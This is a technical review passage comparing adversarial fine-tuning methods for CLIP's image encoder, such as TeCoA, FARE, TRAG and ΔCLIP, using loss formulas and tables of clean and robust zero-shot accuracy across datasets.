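The right-hand side doesn't depend on the text, so if an image's embedding barely moves, its score barely changes for any prompt, including prompts not considered during training. This is the main reason to expect FARE to disturb CLIP's general knowledge less than TeCoA, which only constrains scores for the names of the training classes.

However, the guarantee covers one image at a time, and training reduces the distance only for images in the training set. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs, and the theorem does not limit how far the embedding of a satellite image, for example, can move.

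FARE is also limited by the original CLIP's accuracy. If FARE's loss fell to zero, the new model would classify every attacked image as the original CLIP classifies the clean version, including the original's mistakes. TeCoA learns from the correct labels, so it can become more accurate than the original model on the classes it trains on.

### What the TeCoA loss leaves free

A small example shows how the two losses can disagree. Let embeddings have three numbers, and suppose there are two training classes, "cat" and "car", with text embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A third text, "striped", has the embedding (0, 0, 1) but is not a class name, so TeCoA never uses it. The original encoder maps a clean photograph of a striped cat to (2, 1, 2), a vector of length 3. After fine-tuning, three different encoders might map the attacked photograph to the following embeddings, with τ set to 1 for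 simplicity:

| New embedding | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "car" | Cosine with "striped" | TeCoA loss | FARE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0 |
| (2, 1, −2) | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.54 | 16 |
| (4, 2, 4) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 9 |

The TeCoA loss is log(1 + e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.54 in all three cases because it depends only on the cosines with "cat" and "car". In the second row, the encoder's classification of stripes has reversed, but the loss doesn't penalize this. In the third row, the embedding has doubled in length, which doesn't change any cosine but does affect a program that uses the embedding without normalizing it first.

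Schlarmann and colleagues raise both objections to TeCoA. Only the change in the embedding's direction can lower zero-shot accuracy, because CLIP classifies by cosine similarity alone.

The example exaggerates the freedom because it has only two class names in three dimensions, which leaves one direction entirely unconstrained. ImageNet has 1,000 class names, while an embedding from the ViT-B/32 model has 512 numbers, so the class names may leave no direction unconstrained. But the TeCoA loss for each image is a single number, the probability of the correct class on a logarithmic scale. Many embeddings give the same loss, and it has no term that penalizes distance from the original embedding.

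Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of 500 ImageNet validation images moved from ordinary CLIP's clean embeddings. With a training radius of 4/255, TeCoA shifted the clean embeddings by an average squared distance of 292.7, compared with 47.6 for FARE. An attack of 4/255 increased these figures to 335.0 and 81.9, while the same attack moved ordinary CLIP's embeddings by 903.8. Most of TeCoA's shift was therefore present before any attack. Comparing accuracy is fairer, because FARE is trained to reduce this same distance and the distance includes harmless changes in length.

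The attacks used in training also differ. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, applied both to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the results in CLIP's embedding space. These are the average cosines:

| Image | With the clean image | With the class name | With a detailed caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| After the TeCoA attack | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
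| After the FARE attack | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |

TeCoA's attack does more damage to the image's match with the class name, while FARE's does more to its match with the caption, which also describes other parts of the picture. Waseda and colleagues conclude that TeCoA overfits to the class names. This is plausible, but their claim that TeCoA's attack barely affects the caption match is too strong, since the cosine similarity falls by about a third.

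The objection about length matters for LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, because it uses the output of CLIP's image encoder without scaling it to length one. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder with the robust ones without retraining LLaVA. Its average score on two captioning and two question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 55.2 with the TeCoA encoder and to 65.0 with the FARE encoder, both trained at 4/255. Retraining the part of LLaVA that connects the encoder to the language model might recover some of the score lost with TeCoA.

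### The two training recipes

Mao and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 model for ten passes through the training set, using attacks with a radius of 1/255 and two PGD steps. They report that robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues retested the model that Mao and colleagues had released. They also trained TeCoA and FARE versions of their own at the same radius, for two epochs with ten PGD steps. Both recipes spend 20 attack steps on each training image in total, but the second one concentrates them in stronger attacks. The column "others" gives the average over 13 datasets that the models did not train on:

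| ViT-B/32 model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | Others, clean | Others, 1/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, original recipe | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% | 9.8% |
| TeCoA, new recipe | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 9.6% |
| FARE, new recipe | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% | 2.9% |

The original TeCoA model lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet even though it was trained on ImageNet's labels. With the new recipe, TeCoA gained 8.1 points there, so the earlier loss came from the recipe, not the method. On the other datasets, the new recipe reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 13.8 to 11.0 points without much change in robustness.

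When trained with a radius of 1/255, FARE lost only 3.6 points of clean accuracy on these datasets and matched TeCoA under attacks of the same size. It did much worse under the larger attack of 4/255, so training at the smaller radius gives it little protection against stronger attacks.

For their main experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues used the larger ViT-L/14 model and trained it at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. They again ran two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps of size 1/255. The batch size was 128, and the learning rate rose to 0.00001 before declining. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation OpenAI used to train the original CLIP. They released all four models.

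Schlarmann and colleagues chose these settings using only FARE, on a ViT-B/32 model trained at 4/255. A learning rate ten times higher raised robustness on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% but lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%, so they used the lower rate. Tuning with FARE alone could favor it in the comparison with TeCoA. It is some reassurance that TeCoA did better with these settings than with its original recipe at 1/255, but they did not tune TeCoA separately at the larger radii. They also chose the learning rate partly by accuracy on the 13 datasets in their main results, though the resulting bias is probably small because they had only a few settings to choose from.

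The choice of distance in FARE's loss seems to matter little. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed each average accuracy by at most half a point.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets

To measure robust accuracy, Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first two attacks of AutoAttack for 100 steps each. Both are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other reduces the correct class's lead in score over a chosen wrong class. Mao and colleagues had used a weaker version of the second attack that does not target a particular wrong class.

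Each cell in the table below gives percentage accuracy on clean images, under attacks of 2/255 and under attacks of 4/255. The column headings give the training radius. For ordinary CLIP, the table gives only clean accuracy, because accuracy under attack was 0.0% on every dataset at both radii, except for 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch at 2/255.

| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
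|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3 | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6 | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3 | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 83.3 | 80.7 / 70.2 / 57.4 | 84.8 / 73.0 / 46.6 | 78.4 / 69.7 / 60.9 | 84.7 / 76.7 / 64.1 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9 | 50.1 / 22.2 / 6.5 | 70.5 / 26.0 / 4.8 | 37.9 / 17.9 / 8.4 | 63.8 / 30.0 / 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 / 63.7 / 31.0 | 89.5 / 60.3 / 25.9 | 79.6 / 59.7 / 37.1 | 77.7 / 57.3 / 34.6 |
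| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 60.7 / 35.0 / 17.8 | 69.1 / 35.6 / 13.9 | 50.3 / 33.7 / 21.5 | 56.5 / 36.5 / 20.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 44.4 / 27.0 / 14.7 | 50.0 / 26.7 / 11.7 | 38.0 / 26.5 / 16.4 | 43.8 / 28.3 / 17.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 / 12.8 / 7.7 | 25.4 / 6.2 / 0.5 | 22.5 / 8.0 / 6.6 | 18.3 / 12.8 / 11.1 |
| FGVC (aircraft models) | 31.8 | 14.0 / 5.8 / 1.1 | 26.7 / 5.9 / 0.6 | 11.8 / 5.0 / 2.1 | 22.0 / 8.2 / 2.6 |
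| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 / 27.6 / 9.8 | 70.6 / 31.2 / 7.1 | 38.4 / 24.1 / 12.4 | 58.1 / 31.3 / 12.5 |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 87.9 | 80.1 / 58.8 / 36.7 | 85.5 / 56.5 / 25.6 | 74.3 / 59.2 / 41.9 | 80.2 / 61.6 / 40.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 / 45.2 / 32.8 | 59.7 / 38.3 / 22.5 | 54.2 / 43.0 / 34.2 | 56.7 / 41.6 / 30.9 |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 52.0 | 49.9 / 40.0 / 16.0 | 50.0 / 41.9 / 17.2 | 50.0 / 48.8 / 44.0 | 50.0 / 50.2 / 50.2 |
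| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 / 69.7 / 50.3 | 91.1 / 68.3 / 27.9 | 76.1 / 68.0 / 55.2 | 87.1 / 72.4 / 50.7 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 96.1 / 88.7 / 69.2 | 98.5 / 90.1 / 61.7 | 93.4 / 86.7 / 74.3 | 96.0 / 89.6 / 74.4 |
| Average without ImageNet | 73.1 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 |

On the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, TeCoA's clean accuracy was on average 13.1 percentage points lower than ordinary CLIP's at a training radius of 2/255 and 18.9 points lower at 4/255. FARE lost 6.1 and 12.0 points, about 7 points less than TeCoA at each radius. These losses are measured from the printed CLIP average of 73.1%, but the 13 individual figures average 72.9%, which would make each loss 0.2 points smaller.

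On ImageNet, by contrast, TeCoA's clean accuracy was 5.3 points above ordinary CLIP's at the smaller radius and 0.3 points above at the larger one. TeCoA was trained on ImageNet images and labels, using the same class names as the test, so these results are not zero-shot, and the increase is what ordinary supervised training would produce. FARE used the images without the labels, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points at the smaller radius and 4.5 at the larger one.

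Two of the 13 other datasets are also close to TeCoA's training task. ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, and ImageNet-R has 200 of them, though both contain different kinds of pictures from ImageNet. At 2/255, TeCoA lost only 1.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

TeCoA did worst on datasets whose class names are least like ImageNet's. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are specific makes and models, TeCoA at 4/255 lost 40.0 points and FARE lost 14.1. On Flowers, they lost 40.8 and 21.1 points respectively. This is what one would expect if TeCoA preserves the distinctions among its training classes while others weaken.

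FARE's weak point is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where it lost 37.2 points at 2/255 and 44.3 at 4/255, slightly more than TeCoA at both radii. EuroSAT alone accounts for nearly half of FARE's average loss at the smaller radius. This is probably because FARE preserves embeddings only for images like those it trains on, and ImageNet contains hardly any pictures taken from above. So the "general knowledge" FARE preserves is the match between familiar kinds of photographs and arbitrary texts, and doesn't extend to the embeddings of arbitrary images.

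Neither method was consistently more robust. With a training radius of 2/255, the two were about equal under attacks of that size, but TeCoA was 6.5 points better under attacks of 4/255. With a training radius of 4/255, FARE was better by 3.6 points under the smaller attacks and by 0.5 points under the larger ones.

FARE's 0.5-point lead at 4/255 is almost entirely due to PCAM. That dataset has two classes, tissue with and without a tumor, and FARE scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. A model that always gives the same answer would do just as well, and an attack could not lower its accuracy. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, though FARE still leads under the smaller attack, 45.5% to 41.8%. Robust accuracy was also measured on only 1,000 images per dataset. The typical sampling error is about 1.4 points when accuracy is near 30%, so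 small differences on single datasets mean little.

The best evidence for FARE comes from comparing models trained at different radii. Averaged over 13 datasets, FARE trained at 4/255 has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA trained at 2/255 (61.1% vs. 60.0%), even though one might choose the smaller radius to protect clean accuracy. FARE is also more accurate under both attacks (45.9% vs. 43.6% and 32.4% vs. 27.0%).

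In independent tests, FARE was also more accurate than TeCoA on clean images. Waseda and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 models with both methods at 4/255 and tested them on 16 datasets other than ImageNet. FARE averaged 50.3% on clean images and TeCoA 43.3%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, FARE averaged 22.4% and TeCoA 21.8%, but FARE again had a constant score on PCAM, 48.0% with and without the attack. Without PCAM, TeCoA averaged 21.8% and FARE 20.7%. When Waseda and colleagues tested the publicly released ViT-L/14 models on 12 datasets, FARE led by 8.4 points on clean images and by 0.6 under attack.

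When trained at a radius of 4/255, TeCoA and FARE are about equally robust to attacks of that size, but FARE keeps 7 to 8 points more clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still much lower than ordinary CLIP's. Later methods try to narrow this gap, often by combining a classification loss like TeCoA's with some form of matching to the original model, as *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

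### What the two losses imply for gradients

Neither method was designed to make gradients recognizable. Mao and colleagues wanted CLIP to stay accurate under attack on new tasks, and their abstract does not mention how CLIP's gradients look. Schlarmann and colleagues wanted an encoder that could replace the original in existing systems without retraining those systems. They measure accuracy, embedding distances and the behavior of language models such as LLaVA, but do not examine input gradients and leave explainability to later work.

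The losses nevertheless give some reason to expect a change. TeCoA is adversarial training of an ImageNet classifier whose last layer consists of text embeddings. Aggarwal and colleagues found recognizable gradients in CIFAR-10 classifiers at training radii as small as 1/255, so TeCoA should produce similar gradients, at least for texts that name ImageNet classes.

FARE has no classes, so the comparison with classifiers is less direct. Its loss does limit the size of the gradient for every text at once. Let J again be the matrix of derivatives of the image embedding with respect to the pixels, and let v be any direction of length one in the embedding space. A gradient-sign shift of ε per pixel value moves the embedding along v by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of Jᵀv. If the clean embedding has stayed in place, the attacked embedding is then at least that far from the original,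 so approximately

ε ‖Jᵀv‖₁ ≤ √L_FARE(x) for every direction v

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The gradient of the match score for a text is Jᵀ(t̂ − s û) / ‖f(x)‖, and the vector in brackets has a length of at most one. A low FARE loss therefore keeps the gradient small whatever the text. TeCoA's loss depends only on how the scores of the class names compare with one another, so it puts no such direct limit on the gradients for other texts.

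A small gradient isn't necessarily recognizable, but the off-manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues would explain why FARE's gradients could be. FARE's encoder has to reproduce the original embeddings, which differ between photographs, so it needs some sensitivity to changes along the manifold of natural images. It doesn't need sensitivity to changes off the manifold, so training should remove that first, as in the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

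If that reasoning holds for CLIP, FARE should produce recognizable gradients without labels, and for a wider range of texts than TeCoA. But the poor results on EuroSAT show that training on ImageNet photographs does not control how the encoder responds to very different pictures. This suggests a limit, because making an image from text usually starts from random noise or flat gray, which are also very different from those photographs.

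## Ways to lose less zero-shot accuracy

Since TeCoA and FARE, researchers have reduced the zero-shot accuracy lost in making CLIP robust, but they have not eliminated the loss. In a comparison of seven fine-tuning methods for resisting attacks of 2/255, the best method lost about 7 percentage points of clean zero-shot accuracy, compared with about 9 for FARE and 17 for TeCoA. A larger model trained on attacked images from the start came close to the clean accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, but training it took far more compute.

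All the methods below keep the text encoder fixed and train the image encoder on attacked images. The papers differ in training set, perturbation radius and attack, and they often retrain older methods with settings that differ from the original ones. Accuracy figures are therefore comparable only within one table.

### Matching the original model's predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, blamed TeCoA's losses on overfitting. They found that adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did. Their method, PMG-AFT, attacks images in the same way as TeCoA but adds two terms to the loss. Leaving out the weights on the terms, it is

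L = L_TeCoA(z, y) + D(p(z), p₀(z)) + D(p(z), p(x))

Here x is the clean image, z the attacked image, p the class probabilities of the new model and p₀ those of the original CLIP. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a picture of a cat, the original model's probabilities contain more information than the label, because they also show that a lynx would be a more sensible mistake than a truck.

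One weakness is that the second term uses the original CLIP's prediction for the attacked image. The two models are identical at the start of training, so an image that fools one also fools the other, and the second term then pushes the model toward a wrong answer. A later method, AGFT, drops the hard labels and trains the model to reproduce a softened version of the original CLIP's predictions.

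After training on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, PMG-AFT beat the best earlier method by an average of 4.99 points under attack and 8.72 points on clean images. The gain on clean images depends on how TeCoA is trained. Waseda and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet, using the newer recipe with ten attack steps for TeCoA and the original settings for PMG-AFT. TeCoA averaged 43.3% on clean images and PMG-AFT 43.1%, though PMG-AFT was still 1.8 points better under attack.

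### Limiting drift in the directions that matter to text

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* introduces a method called TRAG and explains what prediction matching fails to protect. Let Δr be the difference between the new embedding of the attacked image and the original embedding of the clean image, both scaled to length one. The match score for a text with scaled embedding t̂ then changes by t̂ · Δr. Matching embeddings, as FARE does, penalizes changes to the embedding equally in every direction.

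Matching predictions penalizes drift in the image embedding only along the differences between the embeddings of candidate texts. For small drifts, the penalty for a pair of texts is proportional to the product of their probabilities. If CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the product is 0.09, but it is almost zero for any pair that includes an unlikely class. The image's similarity to a text outside the list, such as "striped", can change with little penalty.

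TRAG uses a penalty between these two extremes:

L_TRAG = Δrᵀ M Δr

The matrix M sets the price of drift in each direction. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, TRAG measures how the text embedding responds to small changes in the word vectors that enter the text encoder. If J is the matrix of derivatives and n the number of word pieces in the name, the name contributes

W = (J Jᵀ / n)^½

M is a weighted average of these matrices, with more weight on the names that the original CLIP matches to the image. A final scaling keeps the total penalty the same for every image.

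Suppose embeddings had two numbers and M put a weight of 1.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The penalty for a drift of 0.3 would be 0.144 in the first direction and 0.036 in the second, while embedding matching would give a penalty of 0.09 in either. The model can then adapt more freely where the text encoder is less sensitive. Weighting by M assumes that small changes to word vectors represent changes of meaning, although most such changes do not produce the vectors of real words.

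The full training loss is TeCoA's loss plus 15 times L_TRAG. Every model in the table below is a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet with a radius of 2/255. The attack uses two AutoAttack methods at the same radius, run for 20 steps each. The table includes QT-AFT, which adds captions to FARE's loss, and TGA-ZSR, which matches attention maps. The published averages include ImageNet, so the table lists ImageNet separately from the 15 datasets that the models did not train on.

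| Method | 15 datasets, clean | 15 datasets, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 65.9% | 0.4% | 61.9% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 48.8% | 26.5% | 55.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.7% | 56.9% | 23.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 32.0% | 61.2% | 32.1% |
| TGA-ZSR | 51.4% | 28.7% | 70.5% | 38.7% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 30.2% | 55.1% | 24.4% |
| AGFT | 56.1% | 33.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |
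| TRAG | 58.8% | 34.7% | 71.2% | 41.5% |

TRAG has the highest averages among the fine-tuned models, but its lead over FARE in clean accuracy falls from 2.5 points to 1.7 when ImageNet is left out. TRAG's remaining loss of clean accuracy varies widely by dataset, from 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on Caltech101 to 16.2 on Flowers, 20.7 on a dataset of food photographs and 20.9 on the satellite images of EuroSAT.

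The text encoder contributes little to this result. When the TRAG paper replaced M with an equal penalty in all directions and kept the rest of the training the same, the model averaged 58.7% on clean images and 34.4% under attack over all 16 datasets. TRAG reached 59.6% and 35.1%, and FARE reached 57.1% and 29.3%. Most of the improvement over FARE therefore comes from combining embedding matching with TeCoA's classification loss in a good training recipe. Assigning the matrices to the wrong class names lowered TRAG's accuracy by only 0.8 points on clean images and 0.3 points under attack.

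### A large gain from text-guided attention

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, noticed that attacks change which parts of an image match the text. CLIP's image encoder has a feature vector for each patch before it combines them into one embedding. The dot product of each vector with the text embedding gives a coarse map, with 49 values for a ViT-B/32 model. In their examples, the map often highlighted an animal's head in the clean photograph, but the background or another object in the attacked copy.

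Their method, TGA-ZSR, keeps these maps in place. If A is the new model's map for the correct class name and A₀ the original model's, the loss is

L = L_TeCoA(z, y) + α ‖A(z) − A₀(x)‖ + β ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

The second term corrects the map of the attacked image, and the third keeps the map of the clean image from changing. Yu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, with a radius of 1/255 and two PGD steps. The table gives averages over Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets, with both attacks at 1/255:

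| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 64.42% | 4.90% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | 45.81% | 28.06% | 26.55% |
| FARE | 59.85% | 18.25% | 19.78% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60% | 32.51% | 30.78% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.44% | 42.09% | 30.86% |

Yu and colleagues report robust accuracy 23.84 points higher than FARE's and clean accuracy 3.41 points lower. Much of the gain depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the lead over FARE falls to 11.08 points, and the lead over PMG-AFT almost disappears. They also used a smaller β for the AutoAttack experiment (0.009 instead of 0.05), so the 56.44% and the 30.86% belong to different models. They acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited.

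The FARE baseline also looks weak. It is about 10 points behind TeCoA under PGD here, but it matched TeCoA's robustness on other datasets when Schlarmann and colleagues trained it on ImageNet at the same radius with ten attack steps. FARE's accuracy is also higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the two columns may come from different FARE models or evaluation settings.

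The gain did not carry over to ImageNet. Waseda and colleagues say the setup does worse there because it was developed on Tiny-ImageNet. In their test of ViT-B/16 models under AutoAttack at 4/255, TGA-ZSR averaged 10.3% accuracy on 16 other datasets, and FARE averaged 22.4%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because their tables give different clean accuracies for TGA-ZSR. Its average is 51.1% in one table and 56.6% in another, and its Caltech101 accuracy is 15.1% in the first and 78.6% in the second.

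*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. Its ImageNet version of TGA-ZSR averaged 37.93% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack of 1/255 but only 0.07% under AutoAttack at the same radius, so PGD missed damaging perturbations that AutoAttack found. PGD follows the input gradient, and a model can appear robust because its gradients don't lead to those perturbations. The retrained version of TGA-ZSR in the TRAG comparison did not lose nearly all its accuracy under AutoAttack, but it was no more robust than FARE outside ImageNet.

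### Captions and web images in place of class names

To cover more of each picture than a class name does, Waseda and colleagues used a vision-language model to write a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet image. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

L = ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖² + λ L_caption(z, t)

The caption loss is low when the attacked image is closer to its own caption t than to the other captions in the batch. With λ = 10, the attack is optimized both to move the embedding and to break its match with the caption.

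The next table gives averages over 16 datasets other than ImageNet for ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet. The attack is AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images per dataset. The table has no row for ordinary CLIP, so it shows how the robust models differ from each other but not how much accuracy they lose relative to ordinary CLIP.

| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% |
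| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT with class names | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| QT-AFT with captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Replacing the class names with captions raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.5. The wording of the captions also seemed to matter, since removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3% and shuffling the words lowered it to 24.0%. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they fit the idea that captions help preserve more than the identity of the main object.

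QT-AFT's advantage over FARE was less stable. In the TRAG comparison, which used a smaller model and a radius of 2/255, QT-AFT was 1.0 point worse than FARE on clean images and only 0.5 points better under attack. QT-AFT also still trains on ImageNet photographs, and good captions cannot correct for a narrow choice of images.

Xing and colleagues also changed the images. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original training with attacked images, using one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web data. For each batch of 256 pairs, the attack alters all the images together so that they no longer match their texts, and the image encoder learns to restore the matches.

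Web captions are noisy, and attacks based on them can badly distort the embeddings. A fuller version therefore adds two penalties. One keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the original model's embedding of the same image and to the new model's embedding of the clean image. The other does the same with match probabilities. The following averages over 14 datasets are for ViT-B/32 models trained with a radius of 1/255 and tested with AutoAttack at that radius. The older methods used ImageNet for training.

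| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP, no added penalties | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, embedding penalty only | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The embedding penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points without reducing robustness, while the probability penalty mainly improved robustness. FARE kept the most clean accuracy but was much less robust. These results may underestimate FARE's performance because it was trained with only two attack steps here, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

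Xing and colleagues credit AdvFLYP's results to both the web images and the contrastive loss. When they gave ImageNet pictures generated captions and used the same loss, the model was more robust than those from earlier methods but less robust than AdvFLYP. However, in the TRAG paper, all the methods were trained on CC3M, another set of captioned web images, and AdvFLYP scored lower than FARE. With ViT-B/16 models, AdvFLYP's accuracy over 16 datasets averaged 57.0% on clean images and 29.0% under attack, compared with 59.4% and 30.1% for FARE. The contrastive loss has no clear advantage when both methods use the same web data.

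### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the image encoder on attacked images from the beginning, instead of briefly fine-tuning a finished model as the methods so far do. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a set of about a billion image-text pairs from the web, using a mixture of original and machine-written captions. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it.

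To save computation, the team began with small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image width | Attack | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 steps, 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 steps, 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 steps, 8/255 | 128 million |

The full run took about a week on 512 Google TPU v4 units. It processed about 2,000 times as many images as FARE's training, in which Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet.

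The next table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP and with TeCoA and FARE models trained on ImageNet at 4/255. The attack uses two AutoAttack methods at 4/255, each run for 100 steps on 1,000 images per dataset. The last two columns show averages over nine datasets, including Stanford Cars, CIFAR-10, Flowers and EuroSAT.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
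|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

On the nine datasets, ΔCLIP matched ordinary CLIP on clean images and was more than twice as robust as the fine-tuned models. On Stanford Cars it scored 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under attack, while FARE scored 63.8% and 12.7%.

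These results do not show that ΔCLIP became robust without losing accuracy. It is a larger network than the other three, and its training data and captions differ from OpenAI's. An ordinary CLIP of the smaller size trained on LAION-400M reached 89.6% on Stanford Cars, compared with 79.4% for OpenAI's model, so much of ΔCLIP's clean accuracy there may come from web data that suits the task. To measure how much accuracy robustness took away, ΔCLIP would have to be compared with an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same data and captions with the same schedule, and that comparison is missing. The ordinary ViT-H/14 would probably beat OpenAI's smaller model too.

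Some large gaps also remain. On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP scored 37.8% and OpenAI's model scored 61.4%. Under attack, ΔCLIP scored 5.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers often get wrong, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and OpenAI's model scored 77.5%. The ImageNet-A gap may have little to do with robustness, since the ordinary model trained on LAION-400M scored only 46.5%.

### Is the remaining loss unavoidable?

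Part of the loss may belong to the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in some classification problems, robustness reduces clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Their example does not establish that photographs and captions pose such a problem, but a trade-off appears throughout the experiments with CLIP. In the TRAG paper, the clean average over 16 datasets falls steadily as the radius used for both training and testing grows:

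| Radius | TeCoA | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3% | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| 2/255 | 49.2% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| 3/255 | 42.9% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| 4/255 | 37.5% | 47.7% | 54.6% |

Ordinary CLIP scored 65.6% on these datasets. At a fixed radius, a higher weight on TRAG's penalty also raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

The trade-off persists after large-scale training. Wang, Xie and colleagues connected ΔCLIP to the language model LLaVA and then trained the combined system on attacked images. Without this second round of training, the system scored 74.8% on clean images in VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures, and 41.1% under attacks of 8/255. Training with attacks of 4/255 changed these scores to 73.8% and 43.9%, and training with attacks of 8/255 changed them to 69.5% and 52.4%. The second round used far less data than ΔCLIP's own training, so the drop in clean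 accuracy could still be due to too little training.

Other evidence suggests that the loss depends on the training data and training budget. TRAG keeps nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-100 but loses about 20 percentage points on food and satellite pictures, so robustness does not always reduce accuracy by the same amount. The differences between methods at the same radius also show that much of TeCoA's loss was avoidable. ΔCLIP is the strongest evidence because it avoids most of the losses that fine-tuned models show on cars, aircraft and flowers, even though its last training stage uses larger attacks.

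Training on web images does not seem to be enough by itself to preserve zero-shot accuracy. In the TRAG experiments with ViT-B/16, FARE averaged 60.3% on clean images after training on ImageNet and 59.4% after training on CC3M, a modest set of web images. TRAG averaged 63.0% and 61.8%. The averages include ImageNet, which favors the models trained on it, and other training settings may have differed. Still, CC3M brought no visible improvement, so the amount of training probably matters as well as the variety of images. Xing and colleagues report steady improvement as they add web data.

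Limited data and training therefore probably cause most of the accuracy loss in today's fine-tuned models. A smaller loss that grows with the radius may be unavoidable, but no one can say how large it is without an ordinary counterpart to ΔCLIP for comparison.

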